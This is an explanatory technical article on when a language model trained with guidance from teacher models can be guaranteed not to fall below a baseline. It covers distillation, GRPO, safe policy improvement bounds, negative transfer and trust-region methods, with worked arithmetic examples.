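# Learning from outside models without falling below a baseline: what can be guaranteed

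## Policies, teachers and baselines

Developers of language models often train one model with guidance from another, which may be larger, a specialist in code or mathematics, or the same model with a hint added to its prompt. This guidance is rarely good on every task. A model that helps with algebra may do damage on geometry, and a learner trained on its guidance in both can finish worse than it began. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward, provides most of the theory on when a change in behaviour counts as an improvement and how sure anyone can be of that in advance.

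The *student* is the model in training. A *teacher* is any outside model whose outputs or probabilities are used in that training, and it need not be better than the student. The *baseline* is the existing model that the student must not fall below. The student usually starts as an exact copy of the baseline.

The practice is common among the largest models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, Lambert (2025) reports that DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each learned from more than ten specialist teachers, and Kimi K3 from nine.

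### A solution written one token at a time

A model asked to compute 17 × 23, for example, writes its solution token by token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. When it stops, an automatic check, called a *verifier*, compares the final answer with 391 and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) treats text generation as a sequential decision problem, using the standard setup. The *state* is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the *action* is the next token. The next state is the old one with that token appended, so the only randomness is in which token the model picks.

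A *policy*, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A language model is a policy. Suppose the student opens its solution by splitting the product (17 × 20, then 17 × 3) 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it attempts column multiplication, where it tends to drop a carry. We treat each opening as a single token to keep the arithmetic short.

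The *return* is the total reward in one episode, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some problems give rewards during the episode and discount the later ones, but language-model training mostly does neither. The *expected return* J(π) is the average return over all prompts and the policy's random choices. If half the prompts are this product, which the student solves 70% of the time, and half are an easy sum that it solves 96% of the time, then J = 0.83. Because J is an average, it can rise even if the student gets worse on one kind of prompt.

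Three further quantities describe what happens inside an episode:

- The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the policy carries on as usual.
- The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the policy takes action a now and carries on as usual afterwards.
- The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the student finishes correctly 90% of the time after splitting and 40% of the time after starting a column multiplication, then V at the start is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, and the rest follows:

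| Opening | Probability | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the product | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Column multiplication | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Weighted by the student's own probabilities, the advantages cancel: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3. That holds for every policy in every state, because V is the policy's own average. The way to improve is to shift probability towards actions with positive advantage, and policy-gradient methods, the standard training algorithms, do roughly this. They adjust the model's parameters so as to raise the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to its advantage, and to lower it where the advantage is negative. (Textbooks also call the average that they subtract a "baseline". It has nothing to do with the baseline policy.)

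Because an action's value assumes that the policy "carries on as usual" afterwards, a good move for the teacher can be a bad one for a student that cannot follow it up. Suppose a stronger model likes to open with 20² − 3² to reach 391, and finishes correctly 98% of the time from there. The student rarely uses that opening, is shaky on the identity behind it, and finishes correctly 30% of the time. The opening then has an action value of 0.98 under the teacher's policy and 0.30 under the student's, and its advantage for the student is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40.

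### Comparing two policies

Almost everything that follows uses two tools. One measures how far apart two policies are, and the other reuses data from one policy to learn about another.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from distribution P to distribution Q is the average, over draws from P, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

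It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and the order matters. Let the student choose between the two openings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a teacher with 0.9 and 0.1. In natural logarithms:

- *Forward KL*, teacher first: 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.
- *Reverse KL*, student first: 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31.

Those two numbers are close, but forward and reverse KL can differ much more. Suppose a teacher splits its choices evenly between two good methods, and the student puts 99% on one and 1% on the other. Forward KL is then about 1.61 and reverse KL about 0.64. As the student's 1% shrinks towards zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL levels off at log 2, or about 0.69. A student that minimises forward KL therefore has to keep some probability on everything the teacher does, while one that minimises reverse KL can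 drop one of the methods. Lambert uses the customary names for these tendencies, "mode covering" and "mode seeking".

Developers also use reverse KL to discourage the student from drifting away from its starting point. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the divergence between the two. A student can still get worse while staying close to its starting point. Lambert adds that many training runs for reasoning models now omit the penalty.

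The *importance ratio* is the probability of an action under the policy of interest, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. Multiplying each sampled outcome by this ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the expected outcome under the policy of interest, provided the data-collecting policy gives some probability to every action that policy might take. Suppose the student uses splitting with probability 0.6 and column multiplication with probability 0.4, and we want to estimate the success rate of a revised student, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, without running it. The ratios are 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 for splitting and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for column multiplication. With success rates of 0.9 for splitting and 0.4 for column multiplication, reweighting gives 0.6 × 1.33 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80, which equals the revised student's success rate, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4.

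The estimate can have high variance. If the old policy took an action 1% of the time and the new one takes it half the time, every such sample counts fifty times, and a single lucky one can dominate the estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, deals with this by clipping. With a typical setting, once an update has raised the probability of a good action by more than 20%, or cut that of a bad one by more than 20%, the action stops contributing to the gradient for that batch of data. In the example, both openings have already passed the limit. This kind of clipping controls the size of a step. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it leaves the teacher's signal unchanged.

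### Learning from another model

In the oldest method, the teacher writes solutions and the student trains to predict them token by token. If the solutions are a fair sample of the teacher's output, this amounts to minimising forward KL.

The weakness is that the student practises only on text the teacher would write. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanatory article from an AI company, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a novice seldom reaches. An early mistake takes the student into unfamiliar text, where further mistakes are more likely. In classical imitation-learning theory, if the student errs with probability ε per step on the teacher's states, its total loss over L steps can grow like εL², compared with εL if it trains on states it reaches by itself. With one error per thousand steps and a solution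 a thousand tokens long, the student could lose the whole solution in the first case and about one token in the second, up to constants. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, not a theorem about them, because the bound counts disagreements between single actions, whereas distillation compares whole distributions.

*On-policy distillation* fixes the mismatch by having the student do the writing. The student produces a solution, and the teacher, which generates nothing, computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. The training signal for a token is the *teacher margin*:

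$$m_t=\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

A policy-gradient algorithm then uses the margin where it would otherwise use the advantage. With the probabilities from before, splitting the product has a margin of log(0.9/0.6) ≈ +0.41 and column multiplication one of log(0.1/0.4) ≈ −1.39. Training raises the first and lowers the second. The average margin, weighted by the student's own choices, is −0.31, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed. So the basic objective of on-policy distillation is to minimise the reverse KL between student and teacher, token by token, on text that the student wrote:

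$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

On-policy distillation is attractive because it gives every token its own signal and uses little compute. Thinking Machines quotes figures from Qwen3's developers, who started with a student that scored 55.0% on a 2024 competition-mathematics test. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. One practical limit is that the teacher and student usually have to divide text into the same tokens, or the margins have no meaning.

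A deeper limit is that the margin depends only on two probabilities, so it measures agreement with the teacher and never checks the answer, as *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) stresses. If the student's success rates were swapped, so that column multiplication was the opening that worked, both margins would stay the same. Thinking Machines shows a milder case, in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The tokens that opened the wrong line of reasoning received heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer received none because it was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

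Reinforcement learning with a verifier, by contrast, checks the answer but provides little information about individual tokens. The most common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The student writes a group of solutions to the same prompt, the verifier scores them, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a solution receives that solution's advantage. If two solutions out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of a right solution gets about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58, even in steps that were correct. The group average replaces V, so the developer doesn't have to train a second network to estimate it. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero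 and the student learns nothing from the prompt. Some versions skip the division because it inflates the weight of prompts on which nearly every attempt has the same result.

A teacher can help with prompts the student fails to solve by contributing a correct answer. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), several models attempt the same prompts, a verifier scores every answer, and each model trains on the whole pool, so every model is both teacher and student. The importance ratio corrects for which model wrote each solution, but it can become extreme over a whole solution. If the writer typically gave each token a probability of 0.9 and the learner gives it 0.8, the ratio over a hundred tokens is about eight in a million. The scheme therefore uses a per-token average, about 0.89 in this case. This keeps the numbers usable, but the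 exact identity that justified the ratio no longer holds.

### Fixed data and fresh attempts

All of these methods need data, and what anyone can guarantee depends heavily on whether more is available. In *offline* learning the dataset is fixed: somebody recorded what the baseline did and what reward it got, and the new policy has to come out of that record alone. In *online* learning the student makes fresh attempts as it trains, and a verifier or a teacher scores them. (Online is not the same thing as on-policy. A student that trains on a pool of answers fresh from several models is learning online, but mostly from text that it did not write.)

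A new policy is hard to evaluate offline if it relies on actions the baseline rarely took. Suppose the record holds 1,000 attempts at 17 × 23, and only five of them open with 20² − 3². If three of the five succeed, the opening looks better than column multiplication, which works 40% of the time. But an opening with a true success rate of 30% will produce three or more successes in five tries about one time in six. If the new policy would use this opening half the time, each of the five attempts has an importance ratio of 100, so together they carry about half the weight in the estimate of the new policy's success rate. A record's *coverage* is the extent to which it contains the situations the new policy would encounter and the actions it would take. Here, coverage of the opening is too thin to support any confident claim.

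An online learner can resolve the question by trying the opening another few hundred times. This requires computation and a trustworthy verifier, and the student may already have got worse by the time it has the evidence.

Outside guidance is not safe by default in either setting. When Zhang and colleagues let two models pool their answers without correcting for the differences between the models, both ended below their starting scores. Wang and colleagues compared four teachers, and the strongest produced the weakest student. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an idealised distillation step can lower the student's expected return even when the teacher's is higher than the student's. Choosing a good teacher is evidently not enough, so the remaining question is which rule for accepting outside guidance keeps the student from ending up below where it began.

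## What "never worse" can mean

The student from the previous section solved the product 70% of the time and the easy sum 96% of the time, for an expected return of 0.83 on an even mix. Suppose that training with a teacher changes its success rates to 84% on the product and 90% on the sum. Its expected return rises to 0.87, so it has improved on average, but it is now worse for anyone who mostly needs sums.

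Whether this student counts as "never worse" depends on which policy it is compared with, which situations the comparison covers, how certain the result must be, and how large a shortfall is allowed. Published guarantees differ on all of these points, even though they often share a name.

### On average or in every state

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) calls a policy safe if its expected return is at least the baseline's. For a language model, expected return is an average over prompts, so the student above is safe by this definition. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) defines improvement more strictly, requiring the new policy's state value to be at least the baseline's in every state. The student fails this stricter requirement because of the sums.

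The average also depends on the mix of prompts. The student gained 14 points on products and lost 6 on sums, so it breaks even when products make up 30% of prompts. If the developer tests on an even mix but users send four sums for every product, the student's changes lower expected return for users from 0.908 to 0.888. An improvement in every state remains an improvement under any mix of the same prompts.

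Improvement in every state is a demanding requirement, though, because the states include half-written solutions. A student might learn to split the product every time and finish correctly in 90% of attempts, while its success rate after starting a column multiplication, which it no longer practises, drops from 40% to 30%. This student solves more products than before and never reaches the state where it got worse, but it still violates the strict definition. A sensible compromise for language models is to require improvement on every kind of prompt that the developer can score separately.

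All these definitions concern the expected value of a measured reward. A model that meets them can still give a worse answer than the baseline in a single case, or do worse on qualities the reward doesn't measure.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, prove a guarantee on the average for a method that weights the teacher's actions by their advantage for the student. Their experiments include a mild case of the two-task problem. They trained a small Qwen3 model with KDRL, an existing method that combines GRPO with distillation. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 68.3 to 71.5, while its average over seven programming languages on another test, MultiPL-E, fell from 31.4 to 31.0. A drop that small could be noise, but a guarantee on the average would allow a much larger one.

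### Failure probability and slack

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves that if every advantage is known exactly and the environment is finite, the best update within a small neighbourhood of the current policy never lowers the value of any state. In practice, developers estimate advantages from samples, and an unlucky sample can make a bad policy look good.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore let the user choose a performance floor and a failure probability δ. They call an algorithm safe if it returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. Any particular policy is either below the floor or not, so the probability comes from randomness in the data. If a hundred teams each collected their own data and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most five to end up with a policy below the floor.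 Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from a Bayesian version, which holds the data fixed and assigns probabilities to the environments that could have produced it.

Neither version limits how bad a failure can be. A rule with δ = 0.05 may gain a point most of the time and lose forty points in the remaining cases.

Most guarantees also allow some slack, written ζ. With both quantities included, safe policy improvement over a baseline π_b means

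$$\Pr\big(J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Reducing the slack ζ usually takes far more data than raising confidence. In a bound from Laroche and colleagues, the number of samples needed for each action in each state grows with 1/ζ² but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Halving ζ therefore takes four times the data, while making δ ten times smaller takes only a little more. Petrik and colleagues instead use ζ for a guaranteed gain, so in their paper a larger ζ is better.

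Slack can also make a guarantee worthless. If returns run from 0 to 1, every policy satisfies a guarantee with ζ = 1. A theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues bounds the shortfall in any state by εV_max/(1 − γ), where V_max is the largest possible return and γ is the discount factor. The parameter ε limits how far the policy may move from the baseline on actions with uncertain values. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the permitted shortfall is a fifth of the largest possible return.

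### Worse than what?

The obvious comparator is the model the developer started with, but many theorems about training use another one. Sabbaghi and colleagues compare each update with the student model that generated the current batch, and Delgrange and colleagues compare each policy with the one just before it. After the first update, neither comparator is the original model.

A developer might also ask what the same training would have produced without the teacher. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, formalise this question for learners that use data from a related task. Let A be a training algorithm, S the outside data, T the learner's own data and R the expected error. *Negative transfer* occurs when

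$$R\big(A(S,T)\big)\ >\ R\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big)$$

The algorithm has to be the same on both sides of the comparison, or the difference might come from the algorithm and not from the outside data. The definition also applies with a teacher in place of S. Training with the teacher took our student from 0.83 to 0.87. Suppose GRPO alone would have taken it to 0.90. Then the teacher lowered the student's final score by three points, even though the student improved on its starting point.

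Something like this happened in Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments. The starting model solved 82.5% of HumanEval problems at least once in ten attempts. KDRL raised this to 84.4%, but GRPO without a teacher reached 87.9%. This is close to the comparison the definition requires, but not exact, because the experimenters chose hyperparameters separately for each method.

Wang, Dai and colleagues also point out that negative transfer is relative. The better a learner does on its own data, the more easily outside material can hurt it. A student that learns well from a verifier alone is therefore harder for a teacher to improve. Checking whether the teacher helps requires a second training run for comparison. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) observes that in some settings this comparison is impossible because there are no labelled examples of the target task.

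### Weak, strong and robust improvement

Learning from a fixed record involves one more policy, the one that collected the data. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the ARMOR algorithm, Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) call the baseline the *reference policy* and say an algorithm has the policy improvement property if its shortfall below the reference vanishes as the dataset grows. The property is *weak* if the reference must be the policy that collected the data, and *strong* if the reference can be any policy in the class the learner searches, whichever policy collected the data. Much of the literature uses "safe policy improvement" for the weak kind alone.

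Their toy example shows how far apart weak and strong improvement can be. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right end. The record comes from a policy that always goes left, and the reference policy always goes right. Weak improvement guarantees a return of about 0.1, while strong improvement guarantees about 1.0, even though the record contains no step to the right. The stronger guarantee is possible because the learner can consult the reference policy in any state and copy it where there is no data.

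Improvement of either kind is *robust* if it holds over a range of hyperparameters that the developer knows in advance. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term with an algorithm called ATAC. ATAC's guarantee holds for every non-negative setting of its pessimism parameter, but only relative to the data-collecting policy, so it is robust and weak. ARMOR's guarantee is robust and strong. Robustness matters offline because a developer who doesn't know the right setting has to try out policies trained with different settings, and some of those may be the bad policies that the guarantee was supposed to exclude.

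Learning from an outside model usually calls for the strong guarantee. If the record consists of solutions by a model that scores 0.60 on our prompts, a weak guarantee only keeps the new student above 0.60, so the student could drop from 0.83 to 0.61 without violating it. Even if the recorded model scores 0.95, the weak guarantee may not apply, because Cheng and colleagues assume that the learner can represent the data-collecting policy, and a small student may be unable to represent a large teacher. Sometimes the collector's score is meaningless, as with the robots Bhardwaj and colleagues mention, whose data come from activities other than the target task.

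On-policy distillation is a partial exception. The student writes its own training text, so at the first update the policy that collects the data is the baseline, and weak improvement is enough. From the second update onwards, the collector is a partly trained student, so a comparison with the original baseline again requires strong improvement.

The main results so far compare as follows:

| Result | Where it holds | Certainty | Slack | Compared with |
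|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | On average | 1 − δ | None | A floor the user chooses |
| Petrik and colleagues | On average | Certain, if the assumed error bounds hold | None | The baseline |
| Laroche and colleagues | From the starting state | 1 − δ | ζ | The data-collecting policy |
| Nadjahi and colleagues | In every state | 1 − δ | εV_max/(1 − γ) | The data-collecting policy |
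| Bhardwaj and colleagues | On average | 1 − δ | None | Any policy in the learner's class |
| Delgrange and colleagues | In every state | Certain, with exact advantages | None | The previous policy |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | On average | Certain, for an idealised update | None | The current student |

### Many updates in a row

Guarantees relative to the previous policy add up badly. Let each of k updates have slack ζ and failure probability δ. If no update fails, each one loses at most ζ, so the total loss is at most kζ. The chance that at least one update fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not they are independent (this is the *union bound*). So

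$$J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ J(\pi_0)-k\zeta\quad\text{with probability at least }1-k\delta$$

With ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a single update from 0.83 has a floor of 0.82 and at most a 5% chance of failure. After twenty updates, the floor is 0.63 and the failure probability can be as high as 1, so nothing is guaranteed. To get the single-update guarantee for the whole sequence, the developer would need ζ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.0025 for each update, which requires about 400 times as much data per update by the 1/ζ² rule. Language-model training often runs for more than twenty updates. Sabbaghi and colleagues' mathematics runs had 450, over which even a slack of 0.001 per update adds up to 0.45.

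The failure probability is easy to get wrong. Thomas and colleagues' paper originally gave the bound over k rounds as 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. If the rounds were independent, the exact figure would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 64% for twenty rounds at δ = 0.05. But the rounds share training data, so they aren't independent, and Thomas leaves open whether the smaller figure still applies. These are all worst-case numbers. In the original experiments, the algorithms wrongly classified a policy as safe less than 0.6% of the time on one test problem and never on the other two, with 5% allowed.

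One remedy is to keep comparing with the starting model. Thomas and colleagues fix the floor at the initial policy's estimated performance, so losses cannot accumulate across updates, though the failure probability still grows with k. However, a student that has reached 0.90 may still fall back to 0.83. To protect such gains, a developer can also test against the best policy so far.

Even with no slack, a guarantee that covers only the average allows individual skills to get worse. Suppose each update raises the student's accuracy on products by three percentage points and lowers its accuracy on sums by two. After eight updates, products have gone from 70% to 94% and sums from 96% to 80%. The average has risen at every step, from 83% to 87%.

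### Doing nothing is always safe

A rule that returns the baseline unchanged satisfies every definition that compares the result with the baseline, because the values are equal in every state. This holds with certainty and requires no slack or hyperparameters. Similarly, a rule that never updates is never worse than its previous iterate. If the result is compared with the same training without the teacher, returning the starting model is not enough, since that training might have improved it, but ignoring the teacher satisfies the definition. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this kind of solution trivial.

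Real algorithms fall back on the baseline. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm can return no solution, which leaves the existing policy in place. On a standard control problem with 50 recorded episodes, its strictest version never changed the policy, so it was safe but of no use until it had more data.

A guarantee therefore needs a second number beside it: the improvement that the rule can deliver. Petrik and colleagues put this into the objective by searching for the policy with the largest gain guaranteed in every environment consistent with the data. The baseline's own gain is zero, so the best guaranteed gain is never negative. One of their examples has two possible environments:

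| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Even mix of both actions | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All four are "never worse", but only the mix is certain to be better. A common test requires a policy's worst case to be at least as good as the baseline's best case. Here a policy must return at least 2 in both environments, so action 2 passes, but the mix and even the baseline itself fail.

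If the baseline is the best policy in even one environment consistent with the data, no policy can beat it there, so the largest guaranteed gain is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that no gain over ARMOR's own output can be guaranteed either, so running the algorithm again on the same data adds nothing. They tested a practical version on 14 datasets with near-expert reference policies. The learned policy was no worse than the reference on all 14 and clearly better on 5. Copying the reference would also have been no worse on all 14, so only the 5 improvements are evidence that the algorithm learned something useful.

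## When departing from the baseline raises expected reward

A student has to act differently from the baseline somewhere to improve on it. An identity called the *performance difference lemma* gives the exact effect of all these departures on the expected return. Most later work cites the version that Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*.

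### Adding up advantages

Each step of the new student's solution to 17 × 23 can be judged by how likely the baseline would be to finish correctly from there. This probability might be 0.70 at the start, 0.90 after the student splits the product, 0.95 after it works out 17 × 20, and 1 when it writes 391. The changes of +0.20, +0.05 and +0.05 add up to 0.30, which is the final reward minus the starting probability. If the student makes a mistake after the same first step, the probability might go from 0.70 to 0.90, then 0.30, then 0, and the changes add up to −0.70.

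The same cancellation works in any episode. Let V_b be the baseline's state value, r_t the reward at step t and H the number of steps, with V_b equal to zero once the episode is over. Then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t - V_b(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[r_t+V_b(s_{t+1})-V_b(s_t)\big]$$

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a given state and action, the average of the bracket is the baseline's advantage A_b. Averaging over episodes of the new policy π gives the lemma:

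$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}A_b(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The advantages are defined with respect to the baseline, but we sum them over the states and actions that occur under the new policy. With discounting, the term at step t has weight γ^t.

We can check this with the earlier numbers. The revised student splits the product 80% of the time and otherwise continues like the baseline, so its gain is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10. This raises its expected reward from 0.70 to 0.80, matching the result from importance ratios.

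The lemma gives a rule for safe departures. In a state where the student copies the baseline, its average advantage is zero, so only departures contribute to the sum. If the student's average advantage is at least zero wherever it departs, the sum cannot be negative, and the student's expected return is no lower than the baseline's. If the condition holds in every state, and not just in those the student reaches, the same argument shows that the student does at least as well as the baseline from any starting state, which is the strict form of "never worse".

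This works even when the student departs from the baseline many times. Each advantage is calculated as if the baseline takes over after a single action, though the student may depart again at the next token. The next advantage then starts from the baseline's value in the new state, so whatever the student gained earlier is already counted.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A step with negative advantage can still raise expected reward if the student also behaves differently afterwards, and the rule excludes such steps.

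### Estimated advantages

In practice the student has only estimates. Suppose each estimated average advantage is off by at most ε, and the student departs wherever the estimate is at least zero. The true figure is then at least −ε at every step, so

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_b)-\varepsilon H$$

With discounting, the possible loss is ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), or ε/(1 − γ).

For a solution of a thousand tokens and ε = 0.01, the first bound allows a loss of 10, which is useless when returns run from 0 to 1. However, tokens on which the student copies the baseline add nothing to the loss, so H can be replaced by the expected number of departures. A student that departs five times per solution loses at most 0.05. Departing only when the estimated advantage is at least ε removes the loss altogether, but the student may then miss improvements smaller than 2ε.

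The bounds are loose in many cases, but small errors can add up over departures just as slack adds up over updates.

Kakade and Langford quote a similar bound for a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimated state values are off by at most ε, the new policy's value can be lower than the old policy's by up to 2γε/(1 − γ) in any state. The factor of 2 is there because the estimates may be too high for the action the new policy takes and too low for the one it gives up. If values range from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 1.98, which is more than the largest possible loss.

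### New policies visit new states

The lemma requires averaging the advantages over the states the *new* policy visits. A developer usually has data from the baseline, but averaging over the states the baseline visits can reverse the answer about whether the new policy raises expected reward.

A different student splits the product in 99% of attempts and succeeds in 70% of those. In the other 1%, it rewrites 17 × 23 as 17 × 25 − 17 × 2, carefully works out 17 × 25, and succeeds 80% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.701. A candidate policy always starts with the same rewriting but then recalls 17 × 25 from memory, and succeeds only 20% of the time.

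The candidate's opening has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.701 = +0.099, and its second step has an advantage of 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. The baseline reaches that second step in 1% of attempts, so weighting the advantages by how often the baseline reaches each state gives an estimated change of 0.099 − 0.01 × 0.60 = +0.093. The candidate reaches the second step every time, so the true change is 0.099 − 0.60 = −0.501, a large loss instead of the estimated gain.

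Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". More data from the baseline would not help, because +0.093 is the correct average for the states the baseline visits, but those are the wrong states to average over.

### Taking smaller steps

Kakade and Langford's remedy, *conservative policy iteration*, is to mix a little of the candidate π′ into the current policy instead of switching to it:

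$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s)$$

In the example, the gain from a mixture is 0.093α − 0.594α². The first term is the average advantage on the baseline's states. The second is the loss from reaching new states, which is quadratic because the student must follow the candidate twice to incur it, first in the rewriting and then in the memory slip. At α = 0.08 the mixture gains about 0.4 percentage points, but above roughly α = 0.16 it does worse than the baseline.

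Their general theorem has the same shape. Let Ā be the candidate's average advantage on the states the current policy visits, and M the largest size of its average advantage in any single state. On a scale where values run from 0 to the largest one-step reward R,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

Until the mixture first takes one of the candidate's actions, it visits only the states the old policy would have visited, so Ā is the correct average for those states. After that, the proof uses a worst-case bound.

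Choosing α = (1 − γ)Ā/4R guarantees a gain of at least Ā²/8R, but both values are small. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a candidate whose average advantage is a fairly large 0.1, the safe mixture contains 0.025% of the candidate and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

The full algorithm repeats this step. It obtains a candidate, estimates Ā from fresh episodes, and stops if the estimate is too small. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves the return measured from a distribution of starting states that the developer picks. Kakade and Langford recommend a broad distribution so that the learner can find good actions in rarely visited states. They note that an update cannot in general improve both this measure and the return from the real starting states. A developer who wants protection on real prompts therefore has to start from real prompts and accept that the learner will find good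 actions more slowly.

*Trust-region* methods, such as TRPO and its successor PPO, use the same reasoning without the mixture. They try to limit how much each update changes the action probabilities. *Safe Policy Iteration*, a paper on this family of methods, justifies this limit on the grounds that similar policies visit similar states, so the old policy's action values remain a good guide to the new policy's performance.

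The resulting guarantees are very weak for long texts. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical bound for a response of T tokens. The true gain differs from the gain predicted on the old policy's states by at most T(T − 1)δ, where δ is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies at any token. With δ = 0.0001 and a maximum reward of 1, this bound is 1,677 at 4,096 tokens and still 0.99 at 100 tokens.

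Li and colleagues derive better bounds, one of which is 2T√(δD), where D is the divergence summed over an average response. With D = 0.01, this formula lowers the bound from 1,677 to 8.2, and using a second measure of distance lowers it to 4.1. Both are still too large to guarantee improvement, because an update is certain to help only if its predicted gain exceeds the bound. To certify a predicted gain of two percentage points with the 8.2 formula, the product of the two divergences would have to be about 170,000 times smaller. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adapts the theory to undiscounted text. It finds that response length plays the role that 1/(1 − γ) plays with discounting, and that a bound based on average divergence is tighter for long responses.

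But a small average divergence can hide a large change in a rare context. Li and colleagues prove this with a context that appears with probability p and has a divergence of 1, while all others have none. As p shrinks, the average goes to zero and the maximum stays at 1. The memory slip above is an example. PPO's clipping works on one sampled token at a time and doesn't control the maximum, so Li and colleagues propose discarding any response that contains a token over the limit. This catches large divergences in the sampled responses but can miss those in contexts that never come up in the sample.

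### Learned world models

A learner can need fewer real attempts if it practises in a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts the next state and the reward. This makes the problem of new states worse, since the simulator is least accurate in states the baseline rarely visited. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which a model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to a region where every true reward is negative. The data contain almost nothing from that region, so it hardly affects the model's training loss, yet the best policy according to the model leads directly to it.

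Their theory, Deep SPI, limits the importance ratio between the new policy and the current one for every action in every state. If D is the largest ratio, and D is below 1/γ, the true gain is at least the gain in the simulator minus a slack of

$$\zeta=L\left(\frac{\ell_R}{\gamma}+K\,\ell_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here L is the average episode length, ℓ_R and ℓ_P are the simulator's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, and K converts an error about the state into an error about value. Both ℓ_R and ℓ_P are averages over the current policy's own data, whereas older results of this type needed accurate predictions for every action in every state. Deep SPI does not need this because the limit on D keeps the new policy close to the data.

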